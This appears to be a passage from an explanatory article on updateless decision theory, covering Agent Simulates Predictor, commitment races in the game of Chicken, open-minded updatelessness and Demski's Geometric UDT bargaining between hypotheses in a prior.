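The second version swaps the two methods. The agent can now follow the predictor's limited search to the end and establish the forecast. Whether the box is full or empty, the agent can prove that taking both boxes gets it the extra $1,000, so it takes both. The predictor proves that the agent will do this and leaves the box empty. A commenter argues that two-boxing may be right here, because the agent can't prove from its axioms that the predictor's are consistent, and so has no guarantee that the forecast will match its choice.

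*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts a game by Vladimir Slepnev with a similar lesson. A person and a UDT agent, which can simulate the person completely, each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. If the person writes 9, an agent that takes this as given does best by writing 1. The agent's ability to simulate the person therefore lets the person get $9 and leaves the agent with $1.

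An agent can avoid these losses without staying ignorant by first deciding how it would respond to each forecast, then working out the forecast and responding as planned. Agent Simulates Predictor then becomes much like transparent Newcomb. But the agent must understand the problem well enough to choose good responses before it learns the forecast, so it still has to decide how long to think before choosing them.

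### Updating on computations but not on observations

A possible compromise is to update on everything one computes but not on what one observes. An agent that follows this rule never has a reason to avoid thinking. It still pays Nesov's mugger, because it learns how the coin landed by observation, and it still takes one box in transparent Newcomb. The drawback is that it refuses to pay when the mugging depends on a digit of pi that it has already calculated, and it takes both boxes in Agent Simulates Predictor once it has calculated the forecast. A defender of the rule can answer that deals that depend on mathematical facts are probably rare, and that an agent who expects one can commit beforehand.

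Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness, doubts that this is enough. The line between computations and observations isn't sharp. If you read a digit of pi off a calculator, you learn a mathematical fact by looking at a screen. Soto also points out that other agents may not follow the same rule, and may gain an advantage over those who do. An agent can't avoid the problem by binding itself in advance either, because it has to do so before it has thought much, and may bind itself to something foolish.

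The rule is also not self-recommending. An agent that follows it and foresees the deal over pi would want to become one that pays, just as an EDT agent would before an ordinary mugging.

### Chicken and the race to commit

Soto regards these difficulties as part of a general trade-off. Letting your action depend on a piece of information helps you respond well to the facts, but it also lets others influence you through that information. The game of Chicken shows both effects. Alice and Bob drive towards each other, and each can swerve or dare the other to swerve. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

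| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| **Alice dares** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

If Alice plans to watch Bob and respond as well as she can, she will never crash. But if Bob knows this, he will dare, and she will swerve and get −1. If she can commit to daring before he decides, and he learns of it, he will swerve and she will get 0. Each of them therefore wants to commit first.

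Daniel Kokotajlo named the problem of commitment races in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), which describes going updateless as making many commitments at once. In such a race, an agent commits first if it does so before learning about the other agent's commitments, regardless of which agent commits earlier in time. Even thinking about what the other agent might do is a way of learning about its commitments. Agents therefore have an incentive to commit before they have thought carefully.

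Suppose Alice thinks there is a probability *r* that Bob will learn of her commitment and swerve, and that otherwise he has already committed to daring. Committing is worth −10 × (1 − *r*) to her, and waiting is worth −1, so she should commit if *r* is above 0.9. If Bob reasons the same way about her and both put *r* at 0.95, each expects −0.5 from committing, so both commit and each gets −10. Each chose the best policy by their own prior, but the priors were wrong about the other driver.

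Commitment races can be dangerous even when the agents have good intentions. In another of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. They use slightly different formulas for a fair division, so each treats the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they end up at war. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he says he is now glad that he couldn't actually commit himself to anything.

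Soto argues that an agent can't escape the trade-off by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on the information, others can still exploit the dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent is simply being updateless. An agent therefore has to settle in advance what may affect its actions, using the beliefs it has at that point. Soto concludes that no rule can make this choice well for every prior, and agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

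Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent need not fear information, because it reacts to news as its past self would have wanted. It should therefore never have to stay ignorant, unless another agent intends to punish it for what it knows. Soto agreed, and said that describing updateless agents as scared of information had been a simplification. The trade-off is about whether actions should depend on information, and it remains even if the agent learns everything, so Alice and Bob could watch each other the whole time and still crash.

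Yudkowsky also expects very capable agents to find ways of coordinating. Soto has seen no convincing argument that their priors would lead them to compatible policies. Greater intelligence helps agents find ways to cooperate, but it also helps each find ways to get a little more than the others. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation, is working on a partial remedy. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) studies changes to bargaining that would make every party better off if all adopted them, and what might prevent agents from reaching such arrangements.

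### Letting new possibilities into the prior

A prior may give a possibility the wrong weight, or omit it because the agent never thought of it. *Embedded Agency* notes that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation, which may be impossible for an agent that is a small part of the world it reasons about.

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) propose that an agent revise its prior when it thinks of a new possibility. The agent asks what probability it should have given that possibility at the start, then follows the policy that is best by the revised prior, as far as its past actions allow. It still does not condition on its observations.

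Their example is a version of Chicken in which Alice again loses 10 in a crash and loses 1 if only she swerves. Her opponent moves first and predicts her policy perfectly. Alice knows only of "normal" opponents, who swerve if they expect her to dare no matter what they do. So she plans to always dare and expects to get 0. Then her opponent dares, and it occurs to her that some opponents may be crazy and dare no matter what she does.

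Let *c* be the probability Alice now thinks she should have assigned at the start to her opponent being crazy. A policy of always daring is worth −10*c*, because a normal opponent would have swerved. A policy of swerving when her opponent dares is worth −1, because a normal opponent would foresee it and dare. So she should swerve if *c* is above 1/10. If *c* is 5%, she still dares, even though her opponent has already dared. An updateful Alice would swerve whatever *c* was, to avoid the crash.

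Normal opponents can also exploit this openness. If Alice would put *c* at one half, a normal opponent can dare to make her think of crazy opponents, and she will swerve. She then gets −1, when she could have had 0 by sticking to her first plan. If she ignores the new possibility, nobody can exploit her in this way, but she crashes into every crazy opponent. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both the best by the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation, and they prefer being best by the revised prior. In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, a reader objected that being able to revoke a commitment gives up value. The authors replied that the agent loses no expected value by the relevant prior, which is the one it now thinks it should have had.

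The proposal needs a way to set the revised prior. One popular suggestion is to make room for the new possibility while keeping the probabilities of the old ones in the same proportions. Critics object that thinking of something new can also be evidence about the old possibilities. Adding hypotheses can harm ordinary learning too. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that one method of adding them loses the usual guarantee that a learner's beliefs will converge on the true hypothesis, and offers another method that keeps a version of that guarantee.

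Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* extends open-mindedness from new possibilities to the question of which prior is right. He imagines that we know exactly what people value and want to build an updateless AI to pursue it. We have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates, and acting on the wrong one could be catastrophic. We would want the AI to find out which is correct and act on that one, rather than keep weighing both forever. Demski thinks we are in much the same position, since we are still working out which prior we endorse. This gives an agent a reason to update on some questions without updating on every coin toss, but it doesn't provide an exact test for which questions call for updating.

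### Bargaining between parts of the prior

Demski turned this idea into a definite procedure in *Geometric UDT* (2025). He starts with an AI that assigns a probability of one half to each of two hypotheses, that people value puppies and that people value rainbows. It will learn which is true within three seconds of being switched on. Puppies are worth 90 in a world where people value puppies, and rainbows are worth 100 in a world where people value rainbows. If each hypothesis concerns only its own world, the best policy is to make whatever people turn out to value, which has an average value of ½ × 90 + ½ × 100 = 95.

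Now suppose that each hypothesis also counts what the AI would have made in the other world. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbours".

| Policy | Value if people value puppies | Value if people value rainbows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Make the other thing | 90 | 100 | 95 |

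A UDT agent always makes rainbows, even after it has learned that people value puppies.

Geometric UDT treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the agent follows the policy π₀ that an updateful theory would choose. Writing V_h(π) for the expected value of policy π under hypothesis *h*, the agent looks for the policy with the highest product of gains,

∏ₕ [V_h(π) − V_h(π₀)].

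This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing the benefits of an agreement. The agent considers only policies under which no hypothesis does worse than under π₀. In the example, any policy that makes more puppies makes fewer rainbows, so one hypothesis can gain only if the other loses. The agent therefore makes what people value. Under its original prior, this policy scores 5 lower than always making rainbows, but the agent no longer ignores one hypothesis completely.

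A trade between the hypotheses can improve the outcome under both if each is easier to satisfy in the other's world. Suppose the AI can make twice as many puppies in the rainbow world as in the puppy world, and twice as many rainbows in the puppy world as in the rainbow world. If it makes puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world, it achieves 180 under one hypothesis and 200 under the other, compared with 90 and 100 under the updateful policy. Geometric UDT therefore keeps some of the benefits of cooperating across possibilities.

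A commenter thought the right answer in the original example was always to make rainbows, since under either hypothesis we care equally about both worlds, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed, provided that the even odds fully describe what we value. But if we have definite values and don't yet know what they are, he thinks we should prefer a policy that serves them whatever they turn out to be.

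How the agent divides its prior into hypotheses also matters. If the whole prior counts as one hypothesis, the agent maximises a single gain and acts like an ordinary UDT agent. If heads and tails count as separate hypotheses in Nesov's mugging, paying lowers the agent's utility under tails and nothing it does under heads can raise that utility in return, so it refuses. Demski suggests that the agent might still pay sometimes as part of a larger bargain, but he has not worked out how.

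The procedure also fails when two hypotheses are exactly opposed, because any gain for one is a loss for the other. The product of gains is then zero even for a policy that would help every other hypothesis and leave those two unaffected. If the prior is so broad that every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no policy can improve on the updateful one for some hypotheses without harming others. Demski suggests that the agent might then bargain only among a coalition of hypotheses large enough that it very probably includes the true one.
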